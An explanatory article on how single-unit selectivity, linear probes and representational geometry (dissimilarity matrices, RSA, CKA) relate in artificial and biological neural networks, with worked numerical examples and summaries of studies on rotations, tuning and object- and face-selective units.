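# How single-neuron selectivity relates to population-level representational geometry in neural networks

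## Three ways to read a network's activity

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, called its activity. Training adjusts the connections between units until the network's output suits a task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Programmers don't decide what the middle layers will compute, so researchers have to work it out after training from the units' activity, much as neuroscientists work from recordings of the brain. The two fields share many methods.

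Single-neuron selectivity is the degree to which one unit's activity depends on some property of the input, such as its colour. Representational geometry is the set of distances between the activity patterns that different inputs produce across a whole layer. A linear probe falls between the two. It is a simple classifier that an analyst trains to recover a property of the input from many units at once. All three use the same recorded activity but can rank the input's properties quite differently, so an analyst who wants to know what a network "prioritises" has to know what each one measures.

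### The activity table

An analyst shows the network a set of inputs, or stimuli, and records the activity of every unit in one layer. The natural way to store the result is a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write it as a matrix X with n rows and p columns. An invented layer of three units, shown four coloured shapes, might give this:

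| Stimulus | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| red square | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue square | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The stimuli vary in two features, colour and shape. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as the result of applying some function to the input. For example, whether a sentence contains the word "cake" is a feature, and so is whether the sentence is grammatical. These features are properties of the input, so every stimulus has a value for each one whether or not the network uses it. Interpretability researchers also use "feature" to mean a meaningful component of the activity itself, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) do in their survey of methods common to neuroscience and AI, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

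### Columns: the tuning of a unit

A column holds one unit's responses to all the stimuli, and the unit's tuning is how those responses vary. A neuron tuned to vertical edges, for example, responds selectively to them. For a property that varies continuously, such as the angle of an edge, neuroscientists draw a tuning curve. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes this curve as the unit's mean response as a function of the property. If the curve is flat, the unit's activity carries no information about the property.

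Unit A has the simplest tuning in the table. Its activity is 4 for anything red and 0 for anything blue. Unit B also responds more to red, but within each colour it responds slightly more to the circle, and unit C slightly more to the square. A selectivity score expresses tuning as a number. One crude score is the difference between two average responses. Unit B averages 3.5 for red and 0.5 for blue, so its score for colour is 3. It averages 2.5 for circles and 1.5 for squares, so its score for shape is 1. Unit B has mixed selectivity because its response depends on both features.

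One column is often ambiguous. For example, unit A responds identically to the red circle and the red square, so nobody could recover the shape from its response, however precise the recording.

### Weighted sums of columns: the linear probe

Reading along a row instead gives a population pattern, the activity of all units for one stimulus. The pattern can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) calls this the neural state space. The four stimuli give four points in this three-dimensional space.

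A linear probe multiplies each column by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. With weights of 0, 1 and −1 for units A, B and C, the totals for the four rows are +1, −1, +1 and −1. A threshold at zero then separates circles from squares without error, even though units B and C both respond mainly to colour. In the state space, the probe projects every point onto the direction defined by the weights, and the threshold is a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. A feature is linearly separable if such a boundary can divide the stimuli correctly.

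In a real layer with thousands of units, the weights are fitted to data. The standard method comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They take the layer's activity vector h, compute softmax(Wh + b), which turns weighted sums into one probability per class, and fit W and b so that the correct class receives a high probability. The network's own weights stay fixed, so the probe only measures the layer, and they compare it to a thermometer. The fitting problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. They consider error on stimuli outside the fitting set more meaningful, because a probe with very many weights can memorise its training examples. The labels need not come from the network's own task, so an analyst can fit a probe for a feature that the network never had to output.

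Alain and Bengio justify using a linear classifier with an argument from information theory. Each layer computes its activity from the layer before, so no layer can hold more information about the stimulus than its predecessor. Later layers can, however, put that information into a more convenient form. Their example is a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which still contains the lion but in a form where no human reader would find it quickly. A linear probe measures how convenient the information is for a classifier that can only take weighted sums.

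In the example table, the feature that separates the red circle and the blue square from the other two stimuli fails the test. All four rows differ, so they contain the information needed to tell the pairs apart. But the rows for the red circle and the blue square add up to (4, 4, 4), and so do the rows for the red square and the blue circle. Any weighted sum therefore has the same total over both pairs, so no threshold can have all of one pair above it and all of the other below.

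### Distances between rows: the dissimilarity matrix

The remaining reading compares whole rows with each other. To find the squared Euclidean distance between two patterns, subtract one from the other unit by unit, square the differences and add them up. The red circle and the red square differ by 0, 1 and −1, which gives a squared distance of 2. The red circle and the blue circle differ by 4, 3 and 3, which gives 34. Doing this for every pair yields a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM:

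| | red circle | red square | blue circle | blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red circle** | 0 | 2 | 34 | 36 |
| **red square** | 2 | 0 | 36 | 34 |
| **blue circle** | 34 | 36 | 0 | 2 |
| **blue square** | 36 | 34 | 2 | 0 |

These distances are the layer's representational geometry. The units' tuning determines all of them, but the matrix does not show individual units, because its rows and columns both correspond to stimuli.

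Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare systems that have nothing in common except the stimuli. It correlates the entries above the diagonal of one dissimilarity matrix, six of them here, with the corresponding entries of another. The second matrix may come from another layer, another network or a brain. It may also be a model matrix, which the analyst builds from a hypothesis rather than from recordings. The simplest model matrix uses a single feature, with 0 for every pair of stimuli that share its value and 1 for every pair that differ.

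For the example layer, the measured matrix has a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with the colour model matrix and −0.45 with the shape model matrix. The layer still carries information about shape, since the probe recovered it perfectly. The shape correlation is negative because, with only four stimuli, the two model matrices correlate at −0.5 with each other, so any layer whose distances closely follow colour will score near −0.5 on shape. The small contribution of shape to the distances raises the score only slightly, to −0.45.

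Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a related score, between 0 and 1, for how closely two systems agree in the inner products between their activity patterns, once the analyst has subtracted each unit's mean; in the linear form that Kornblith and colleagues mostly use, for activity tables X and Y, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

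where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

### Where the methods came from

All of these methods have roots in the study of brains, and the column came first, because early electrodes could follow only one cell or a few at a time. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded from individual cells in the part of the cortex that receives visual input. In a longer study, *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), they advanced fine tungsten electrodes into the brains of anaesthetised cats, projected spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen, and worked out which shapes, positions and orientations changed each cell's firing. They wrote that this approach was necessary for understanding individual cells but failed to deal with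 the relationship of one cell to its neighbours.

Reading activity as a pattern owes much to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records from thousands of small volumes of brain tissue, or voxels, each containing many neurons. Haxby (2001) measured responses in ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, while people looked at faces, cats, man-made objects and nonsense pictures. Researchers had usually asked which patch of cortex responds most to faces. Haxby's team tested whether the pattern across the region identified the category, even when they excluded the patches that responded most to it, and argued that the representations of faces and objects are spread out and overlap. In a later article by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Haxby named decoding stimuli from patterns of activity as the first of the paper's two major contributions.

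Testing a computational model against brain data by comparing activity patterns directly requires matching units of the model to voxels or cells, and usually there is no good way to do this. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains, two species, or fMRI with electrode recordings. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed avoiding it by comparing dissimilarity matrices instead of the activity patterns themselves. The idea that similarities can characterise a mental representation was already old in psychology.

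The newer methods have not replaced the older ones. A review of population methods, *The geometry of cognition* (2026), still begins with single-unit coding and calls it essential for interpreting selectivity. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) applies all three levels of description to the same networks, which were trained to predict activity in mouse visual cortex. It examines the tuning of individual hidden units, the geometry of the population, and linear readouts of orientation, contrast and motion. It measures geometry by how quickly variance falls from the largest dimension of the activity to the smallest, so "geometry" in this literature does not always mean an RDM.

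### Four meanings of "the network prioritises this feature"

A claim that the example layer prioritises colour over shape may mean that more units respond to colour. That is a count over columns, and it depends on the analyst's threshold. All three units' average responses to red and blue differ by at least 3. For units B and C, the average responses to circles and squares differ by 1, so a lenient threshold gives two shape units and a strict one gives none.

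They may instead mean that colour accounts for more of the layer's variance. Lampinen and colleagues measure this by fitting a linear regression that predicts every unit's activity from the feature's value, then taking the share of the total variance, summed over units, that the regression accounts for. The variances of the three columns are 4, 2.5 and 2.5, a total of 9. Colour accounts for 8.5 of that, or 94%, and shape for the remaining 0.5, or 6%. These shares can be added because colour and shape vary independently across the four stimuli; with correlated features, the same variance could count twice. RSA and CKA are closest to this second meaning. Euclidean distances and inner products add up contributions from every unit without rescaling them, so a feature with a large share of the variance also tends to have a large influence on the comparison. In the example, changing only the colour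 moves the pattern by a squared distance of 34 and changing only the shape moves it by 2, the same 17 to 1 ratio as their shares of the variance.

A third possible meaning is that colour is easier to decode. A probe measures this by predicting the feature from the activity, the reverse of the variance calculation. On the noiseless table, it decodes both colour and shape with 100% accuracy. But along the best direction for each feature, red and blue lie about 5.8 apart and circles and squares only about 1.4, so if every unit had equal and increasing noise, decoding would fail for shape long before it failed for colour. Two features can therefore have equal accuracy even when they differ greatly in variance or in how robustly the layer encodes them.

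The last meaning is causal, that the network's output depends on colour. No calculation on the activity table can establish this, because it depends on what later layers do with the activity. The output depends only on colour if the next layer uses only unit A, and only on shape if the next layer uses unit B minus unit C. The table, selectivity scores, probes and RDM are identical in both cases. To tell them apart, the analyst has to intervene, for instance by ablation, which means silencing a unit or a direction in the state space and checking what the network can no longer do. Setting unit A to zero would destroy the output in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

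Researchers differ over how much of this a claim about representation should include. He and colleagues sort methods by the levels of explanation that the vision scientist David Marr proposed. They place decoding and population geometry at the level of algorithms and representations, and both single-neuron selectivity measurements and causal manipulation at the level of physical implementation. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) divides the evidence into sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality, and does not treat any region of the resulting space as stronger evidence than another. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Representation biases* (2025). They count activity as a representation insofar as an observer can reliably decode the expected content from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected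 way. This standard combines the third and fourth meanings, but sets no minimum number of units or share of variance.

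## How tuning determines geometry, and what geometry leaves open

The tuning of a layer's units determines its geometry, but many different sets of tuning curves produce exactly the same distances, so an analyst cannot infer the tuning from the distances alone.

### Distances are sums over units

Let $f_i(s)$ be the response of unit $i$ to stimulus $s$, in a layer of $p$ units. The squared Euclidean distance between the patterns for stimuli $s$ and $t$ is

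$$d^2(s,t)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\bigl(f_i(s)-f_i(t)\bigr)^2 .$$

Each term depends on a single unit. For example, the squared distance between the red circle and the blue circle is 34, of which unit A contributes 16 and units B and C contribute 9 each. The layer's matrix of squared distances is therefore the sum of the matrices of squared differences for each unit. A unit with flat tuning adds nothing to this sum. A unit whose response changes twice as much as another's adds four times as much, so a few units with a large range can account for most of a squared distance.

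Inner products are also sums over units. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) defines the similarity of two stimuli as $\sum_i f_i(s)f_i(t)$. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) divides the same quantity by the number of units $p$ and calls the result the kernel $K$. Distances follow from the kernel, because $d^2(s,t)/p=K(s,s)+K(t,t)-2K(s,t)$. Recovering inner products from distances requires choosing an origin, because distances do not depend on where zero activity lies.

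As a continuous property such as an angle changes, the response patterns trace out a curve. If one unit responds as the cosine of the angle and another as its sine, the curve is a circle, and the squared distance between the patterns for two angles is $2-2\cos(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, which depends only on the difference between the angles. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the circle stretches into an ellipse as the offset between the two tuning curves grows beyond 90°.

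### The effect of tuning width

Kriegeskorte and Wei compare two populations that encode the orientation of an edge. In both, every unit has a bell-shaped tuning curve and the preferred orientations are evenly spaced, but the curves are narrow in one population and wide in the other. The comparison uses Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the activity is to small changes around a given stimulus value. If the units have independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, it is the sum of the squared slopes of the tuning curves:

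$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{p} f_i'(\theta)^2 .$$

No decoder can reliably detect a difference in $\theta$ smaller than a constant divided by $\sqrt{J(\theta)}$, where $J(\theta)$ is the Fisher information. The allocation of Fisher information is how $J$ varies across stimuli, and it shows where the population is precise and where it is coarse.

Narrow and wide curves have the same allocation, since $J$ is flat over orientation in both populations. The amount differs. Doubling the width doubles the number of units that respond to a given edge, but it halves every slope and so quarters every squared slope, which leaves half the Fisher information. (For a property with two dimensions, such as a position on a plane, four times as many units respond and the amount stays the same.)

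The geometries differ much more. With narrow tuning curves, two edges 30° apart may activate entirely separate sets of units. Their patterns are then as far apart in the state space as those of two edges at right angles, because neither pair shares any active units. With wide curves, edges 30° apart share many active units, so their patterns lie much closer together than those of edges 90° apart. The wide population's patterns form roughly a circle, with almost all of their variance in two dimensions, whereas the narrow population's patterns spread over many dimensions.

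Fisher information does not capture this because it depends only on the distances between neighbouring stimuli. In another example, Kriegeskorte and Wei place 30 stimuli at equal steps along a line of fixed length in the state space of two units, then bend the line into a curve and finally into a fold. The steps between neighbours stay the same, and so does the Fisher information at every point. But the fold brings stimuli from opposite ends of the line close together, and a decoder confuses them when the noise is high. Fisher information measures how easily nearby stimuli can be distinguished, while the full set of distances measures this for every pair of stimuli, provided that the noise is equal in all directions and does not depend on the stimulus.

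A change in tuning can also change the geometry without changing what the layer can do. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth give an example with four units whose preferred directions sit 90° apart on a circle. Each unit's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero where the cosine is negative. If the test stimuli coincide with the preferred directions, each one activates a single unit, and the squared distance between responses to stimuli 90° apart is 2. Rotating all four preferred directions by 45° makes each test stimulus activate two units at 0.71 each. Neighbouring stimuli then share one active unit, so the squared distance between their responses falls to 1, while the squared distance for opposite stimuli stays at 2. A linear readout with suitable weights recovers the stimulus perfectly in both cases.

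They found the same effect in 1,000 small networks trained to reproduce rotated copies of one handwritten character. The more two networks differed in this offset, the lower their CKA score (a correlation of −0.91), yet the offset had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the images (0.03). The effect shrinks quickly as the number of broadly tuned units grows, but in small or sparsely active layers, a difference between two dissimilarity matrices may reflect only where the tuning curves happen to fall.

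### Rotating the activity space

To rotate the activity space, replace every pattern $x$ with $Qx$, where $Q$ is a square matrix that satisfies $Q^{\top}Q=I$. Each new unit is a weighted sum of the old ones. For any two patterns $x$ and $y$,

$$\lVert Qx-Qy\rVert^2=(x-y)^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,(x-y)=\lVert x-y\rVert^2 ,$$

so no distance changes. The condition on $Q$ also allows mirror reflections. Adding a constant to a unit's activity changes no distance either, because the constant cancels in every difference. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that no other transformations preserve the geometry. If two layers with the same number of units have identical distances for a set of stimuli, some combination of rotation, reflection and shift therefore turns one layer's patterns into the other's. The guarantee covers only the stimuli in the set, and the layers may still differ on others.

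A two-unit example shows how this affects selectivity. The input has two features, $a$ and $b$, each equal to −1 or +1, and all four combinations occur equally often. In the original layer, unit 1 is $3a$ and unit 2 is $b$. In a second layer, the units are instead $(3a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(3a-b)/\sqrt2$, which is a 45° rotation of the original layer followed by a sign change in one unit.

| a | b | Unit 1: 3a | Unit 2: b | New unit 1: (3a+b)/√2 | New unit 2: (3a−b)/√2 |
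|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| +1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | 1 | −1.41 | −2.83 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2.83 | −1.41 |

In the original layer, the squared distance is 36 between two stimuli that differ only in $a$, 4 between two that differ only in $b$, and 40 between two that differ in both. The new layer has the same three squared distances, but changing $a$ now changes both units' responses by 4.24, so each unit contributes 18 to the 36.

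The two layers have quite different tuning. In the original layer, one unit responds only to $a$ and the other only to $b$. In the new layer, each unit has a variance of 5, of which $a$ accounts for 4.5, or 90%. Counting the units that depend mainly on each feature therefore gives one each in the original layer, but two for $a$ and none for $b$ in the new one. Across the whole layer, $a$ accounts for 90% of the variance in both cases. So the rotation changes how much the network prioritises each feature if we measure priority by number of units, but not if we measure it by share of variance.

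An unregularised linear probe with access to all the units can also decode the same information from both layers. It reads $b$ exactly with weights of 0 and 1 in the original layer, and with weights of 0.71 and −0.71 in the new one. In general, a probe with weights $w$ on the old units gives the same output as one with weights $Qw$ on the new units. Penalising the sum of squared weights makes no difference, because $w$ and $Qw$ have the same length. Penalising the sum of absolute weights does make a difference, because the sum for reading $b$ is 1 in the original layer and 1.41 in the new one. A probe restricted to one unit can read $b$ from the original unit 2, but no threshold on either new unit separates the two values of $b$.

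Kriegeskorte and Wei rotate and shift the responses of their population with wide bell-shaped tuning curves. The new tuning curves are weighted sums of the old ones and look nothing like them, but the dissimilarity matrix and the Fisher information stay the same. Kriegeskorte and Wei conclude that one cannot tell from the geometry whether a few selective neurons encode a distinction or many neurons encode it together.

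Bordelon and Pehlevan applied a random rotation to recordings of about 20,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of a mouse viewing striped patterns at different angles. The neurons' tuning curves looked quite different after the rotation, but the kernel was identical. They then trained a linear readout on each version to reproduce a function of the angle. Both readouts learned the same function and made the same errors, whatever the number of training examples. According to their theory, this happens because the readout's answer for a new stimulus is a weighted sum of the kernel values between that stimulus and the training examples, so the individual neurons affect it only through the kernel.

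### When the axes matter to the network

Besides taking weighted sums, many networks also set each unit's negative activity to zero. This turns the original two-unit layer's patterns into (3, 1), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are all still different. The new layer's patterns become (2.83, 1.41), (1.41, 2.83), (0, 0) and (0, 0), so the value of $b$ is lost whenever $a$ is −1. A rotation can therefore change which features the network's output can depend on, even though it leaves the dissimilarity matrix unchanged.

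In some parts of a network, the choice of axes doesn't affect the output. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, consists of a series of blocks that each add their result to a shared vector called the residual stream. A block first multiplies this vector by a weight matrix $W$. If an engineer rotates the stream by $Q$ and replaces $W$ with $WQ^{\top}$, the product stays the same, since $WQ^{\top}Qx=Wx$. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to rotate the activity between the blocks of language models, with matching changes to the weights that write to the stream, without changing the output. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out an exception in transformers that use LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the average activity over units and so treats the direction in which all units have equal activity differently from all others.

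Inside a block, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the hidden units would change the output. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of orientation tuning in image-processing transformers, followed individual hidden units through training and used the coordinates of the residual stream only as a baseline. The residual stream can be rotated without changing what the network does, so the number of selective units there could change completely while the network's behaviour stayed the same. Comparisons of separately trained networks suggest that training still often favours particular axes.

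### Limits on the possible tunings

Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and this rules out many rotations. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) proved that it rules out all of them, except those that only reorder the neurons, if the tuning curves in a non-negative population differ enough from each other. Every other non-negative population with the same inner products then contains the same tuning curves in a different order. Roughly, "enough" means that the smallest convex region around all the activity patterns must be close to a box with its sides along the axes, so that any other rotation would push some activity below zero. In one of their examples, two neurons have bell-shaped tuning to position. Only that pair of curves fits the inner products if the curves lie well apart, but if they overlap heavily, a rotation gives two different curves that fit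 just as well. The condition is sufficient, and Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that it is also necessary.

The two-unit layer satisfies the theorem's conclusion after a shift that makes its activity non-negative. With units $3a+3$ and $b+1$, the four patterns are (6, 2), (6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Because (6, 0) and (0, 2) lie on the axes, any rotation or reflection other than swapping the units would make some response negative.

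But this argument needs inner products measured from zero activity. Shifts don't change distances, so a Euclidean dissimilarity matrix alone cannot exclude a layer that was rotated and then shifted upwards. For example, adding 2.83 to both of the mixed units in the table gives a layer with no negative activity and the same distances of 36, 4 and 40. CKA leaves the same ambiguity because it subtracts each unit's mean. The shifted mixed layer does need more activity, an average total of 5.66 per stimulus compared with 4 for the selective layer.

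Bordelon and Pehlevan tested whether the mouse's brain uses a tuning that keeps total activity low. They rotated the recorded responses at random, gave each rotated population the smallest shift that made it non-negative, and added up the activity. The real neurons were much less active in total than the rotated ones, for both striped patterns and natural images. They were also more selective, each responding strongly to a smaller share of the stimuli. A numerical search found a rotation with even lower activity, but the result still gives a reason for a brain to use some tunings rather than others with the same geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei suggest that some tunings may also be easier to learn, and that a downstream neuron receiving input from only part of a population benefits if the information relevant to it is concentrated there.

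### Reading tuning from correlations between units

A dissimilarity matrix compares stimuli. An analyst can also compare units by correlating every pair of columns in the activity table. The resulting matrix has one row and one column per unit, and no entries for individual stimuli.

For an activity table $X$, the inner products between stimuli are $XX^{\top}$ and those between units are $X^{\top}X$. Rotating the activity space leaves $XX^{\top}$ unchanged but generally alters $X^{\top}X$. In the two-unit example, the original units have a correlation of 0 and the new units have a correlation of 0.8, although the dissimilarity matrices are identical. Reordering the stimuli rearranges $XX^{\top}$ but leaves $X^{\top}X$ unchanged. A matrix of correlations between units therefore contains information about tuning that an RDM lacks, but it doesn't show which stimulus produced which response.

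Lässig (2026), in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, tested whether such a matrix is enough to work out what each neuron prefers. The main data come from 12,894 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse, recorded over 13 sessions in which the mouse saw the same film clips. Lässig split the neurons into training and test halves and trained a transformer to predict preferred orientations. Its only input was the correlation matrix of 512 neurons drawn from one half. Training used the known preferences of neurons in the training half, but for the test neurons the transformer had no labels and no information about the film.

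The average error on the test neurons was 25°. Random guessing would give 45°, because orientations repeat every 180°. Always guessing the best single orientation would give 41°, because some orientations are more common than others. A linear readout of each neuron's own responses, with the film frames in a known order, had an error of 20°. Most of the information about orientation in the responses was thus still present in the correlations. But some of the accuracy depended on the particular clips, since the error rose to 34° when Lässig computed the training and test correlations from different parts of the film.

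Surprisingly, the decoder could find absolute orientations. Lässig sorted the neurons into eight classes by preferred orientation and averaged the correlations within and between classes. Neurons with similar preferences had similar responses, and the average correlation depended mostly on the angle between two classes. If it depended only on that angle, the correlation matrix would stay the same after any rotation of the orientation circle, which adds a fixed angle to every preference, or any reflection, which reverses the order of the angles. Eight classes have 8 rotations (counting the rotation by zero) and 8 reflections, so 16 labellings of the classes would fit equally well. The decoder could then learn which classes are neighbours, but not which one is at 0°. These symmetries act on the labels of the neurons' preferences, unlike the rotations of the activity space that preserve an RDM.

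The real correlations depart from this symmetry. In the primary visual cortex, neurons that prefer orientations near 90° respond more similarly to each other than neurons that share any other preference. Their average correlation was 1.77 times the average for the other seven classes. Lässig checked the effect by comparing the class matrix from one half of the neurons with the matrix from the other half under all 40,320 possible labellings. The correct labelling gave the best match. When Lässig averaged out everything except the dependence on angular difference, the 16 equivalent labellings tied for the best match.

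The decoder's error was still 27° with equal numbers of neurons from every class, so the larger size of the 90° class can't be the main explanation for its performance. In simulated populations with perfectly symmetric correlations, the error was 54°, which fell to 30° after Lässig applied the best single rotation or reflection to all the answers. Adding extra similarity among neurons that prefer one orientation reduced the error to between 2° and 4° in all 15 runs, without that correction. This asymmetry is therefore enough to determine the angles in simulation. It is less certain that it does so in the mouse, because Lässig's attempt to remove it from the real data accidentally gave the decoder the correct labels.

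The decoder works much better for neurons that prefer orientations near horizontal or vertical than for those that prefer diagonals. In the recordings, the error was 19° for neurons with preferences within 15° of horizontal or vertical, and between 36° and 39°, not far from guessing, for those within 15° of a diagonal. A wrong choice among the 16 labellings cannot explain this difference, because the best overall rotation or reflection of the answers improved the average error by less than 0.1°. Giving diagonal preferences more weight in training did not help. The correlations seem to carry information about how close a neuron's preference is to horizontal or vertical, but much less about which diagonal it prefers.

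Lässig also tested the decoder on animals it had not seen, using recordings from 33 mice that watched moving stripes. When all the neurons in a matrix came from one unseen animal, the average error was 43°, about the same as for the best constant answer. Matrices that mixed neurons from several unseen animals gave errors of roughly 35° to 38°. Lässig attributes the failure on single-animal matrices mainly to the small number of neurons per animal, between 171 and 633, because samples of 128 neurons from one animal then overlap heavily and give the decoder little variety to learn from. In the first mouse, where each session recorded about 1,000 neurons, samples from a single session gave an error of 31°. The single-animal populations did contain the information, since a decoder with access to their actual responses had an error of 34°. Transfer to a new brain does not seem to be the problem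 either, because single-animal matrices did hardly better when the animals had also supplied training neurons.

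## Measuring a unit's selectivity and testing whether it matters

The distances between population responses don't determine how individual units are tuned, so an analyst has to score each unit separately to learn what it responds to. Several scores are in common use, and they often classify different units as selective. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the network depends on the unit.

### Four ways to score a unit

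The class selectivity index compares the class that a unit responds to most with all the other classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from similar indices in neuroscience. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its best class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for the remaining classes, then

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}} .$$

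A unit that averages 0.9 for its best class and 0.1 for the rest scores (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. The score is 0 if the average is the same for every class, and 1 if the unit responds to only one class. The score makes sense only for non-negative activity, so researchers compute it after the network has set negative values to zero.

An analyst can also apply the variance measure from the first section to a single column. For a feature with several classes, the share of the unit's variance that the feature explains is

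$$R^2=\frac{\sum_c p_c\,(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of stimuli in class $c$, $\mu_c$ is the unit's average for that class, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are its overall mean and variance. This measure uses every class average, not just the highest. Suppose a unit responds with 1 to every image from five of ten equally common classes and with 0 to everything else. Class explains 100% of its variance, but its class selectivity is only 0.38.

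A unit's precision is the largest share of the images that activate it most strongly that belongs to a single class. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, computed it from the top 60 images. They followed an earlier study in which Bolei Zhou and colleagues classed a unit as an object detector if its precision was above 0.75.

Signal-detection measures treat the unit as a detector with a threshold. Recall is the share of the class's images that lie above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images that lie below it. Informedness combines the two:

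$$\text{informedness}=\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1 .$$

The selectivity score is 1 for a unit that perfectly detects a class and 0 for a unit that exceeds the threshold equally often for inputs inside and outside the class. The analyst computes the score for every threshold and every class, and keeps the highest value.

These measures can rank the same units in opposite orders. For example, a test set might contain 100 images, ten from each of ten classes, one of which is butterflies. Unit P's activation is 10 for two of the butterfly images and 0 for all other images. Unit Q's activation is 3 for every butterfly image and 1 for all other images. Unit R's activation is 5 for every butterfly image, 6 for one image from each of the other nine classes, and 0 for the rest.

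| Measure | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Variance explained by class | 18% | 100% | 37% |
| Precision among the top two images | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Highest informedness | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Class selectivity ranks P highest and Q lowest, while variance explained and informedness rank Q highest and P lowest. Unit P misses eight of the ten butterflies, but this doesn't lower its class selectivity because the index uses only averages. Unit Q separates butterflies from everything else perfectly, but its class selectivity is only 0.50 because it has a constant background activity of 1. Subtracting that background would raise its class selectivity to 1 and leave the other three measures unchanged. Unit R has a precision of only 50% because its top two images come from two different classes, neither of them butterflies, yet a threshold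 of 4 would include every butterfly and only nine of the 90 other images.

Unlike squared distances, the four measures don't depend on the scale of a unit's activity, so a layer could contain many highly selective units that together barely affect its dissimilarity matrix. Counting selective units measures how many units a network devotes to a feature, which is only the first of the four meanings of "prioritises".

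### Object detectors under stricter measures

Gale and colleagues applied these measures to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that many studies of selectivity have used. They recorded about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers while it correctly classified 721,536 photographs. In the last of these layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers responded more strongly to every image of one class than to every other image. The closest unit responded more strongly to 8% of the monarch butterfly images than to any image of another class.

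Another unit had a class selectivity of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98, so it counts as a monarch butterfly detector by the older criterion. Of its top 60 images, 59 were monarchs, but the dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but also far more images of other things. The unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, also responded to monarchs, but most of the images above its best threshold were of something else. Gale and colleagues put this share at over 99%, although an informedness of 0.91 with these numbers of images allows at most about 98%.

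A unit can have such a high informedness and still be wrong so often because only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch. To produce more hits than false alarms, a unit would have to stay below its threshold for more than 99.8% of the other images. That is a strict standard for a single hidden unit, since the output layer can combine thousands of them. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as an object detector is partly a matter of terminology, but their results show that the butterfly units respond to some feature that is more common in photographs of monarchs than in others, rather than to monarchs as such.

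They also tested a popular way of finding out what a unit responds to, generating artificial images that activate it as strongly as possible. Volunteers judged whether each set of these images had a recognisable object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of volunteers said the images did for 59% of the output units, but for only 3% to 4% of the units in the two hidden layers tested. For those few hidden units, the object that people named usually differed from the class that activated the unit most on average.

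In the doctoral thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) compared several measures of selectivity across a wide variety of smaller networks. The common measures could not capture the full range of selectivity because they gave many units scores near the minimum or maximum.

### Four measures of face selectivity

More recent work finds a similar disagreement for faces. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, studied a network that had learned to recognise both faces and objects. The network is convolutional, so it applies each of its filters, or kernels, at every position in the image. Lado and Dobs treat each position as a separate unit and also score whole kernels. (Most of the ablation studies below treat a whole kernel as one unit.)

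One study compared four criteria for face selectivity. The Face Selectivity Index identifies units that respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other images. d′ measures the difference between the average responses to faces and to other images, relative to how much the responses vary. The other two are statistical tests of whether a unit responds more to faces than to other categories. Up to 20% of single units were face-selective by the Face Selectivity Index, but no more than 3% were by any of the other criteria. For whole kernels, d′ was the most lenient criterion, with up to 35% counted as face-selective.

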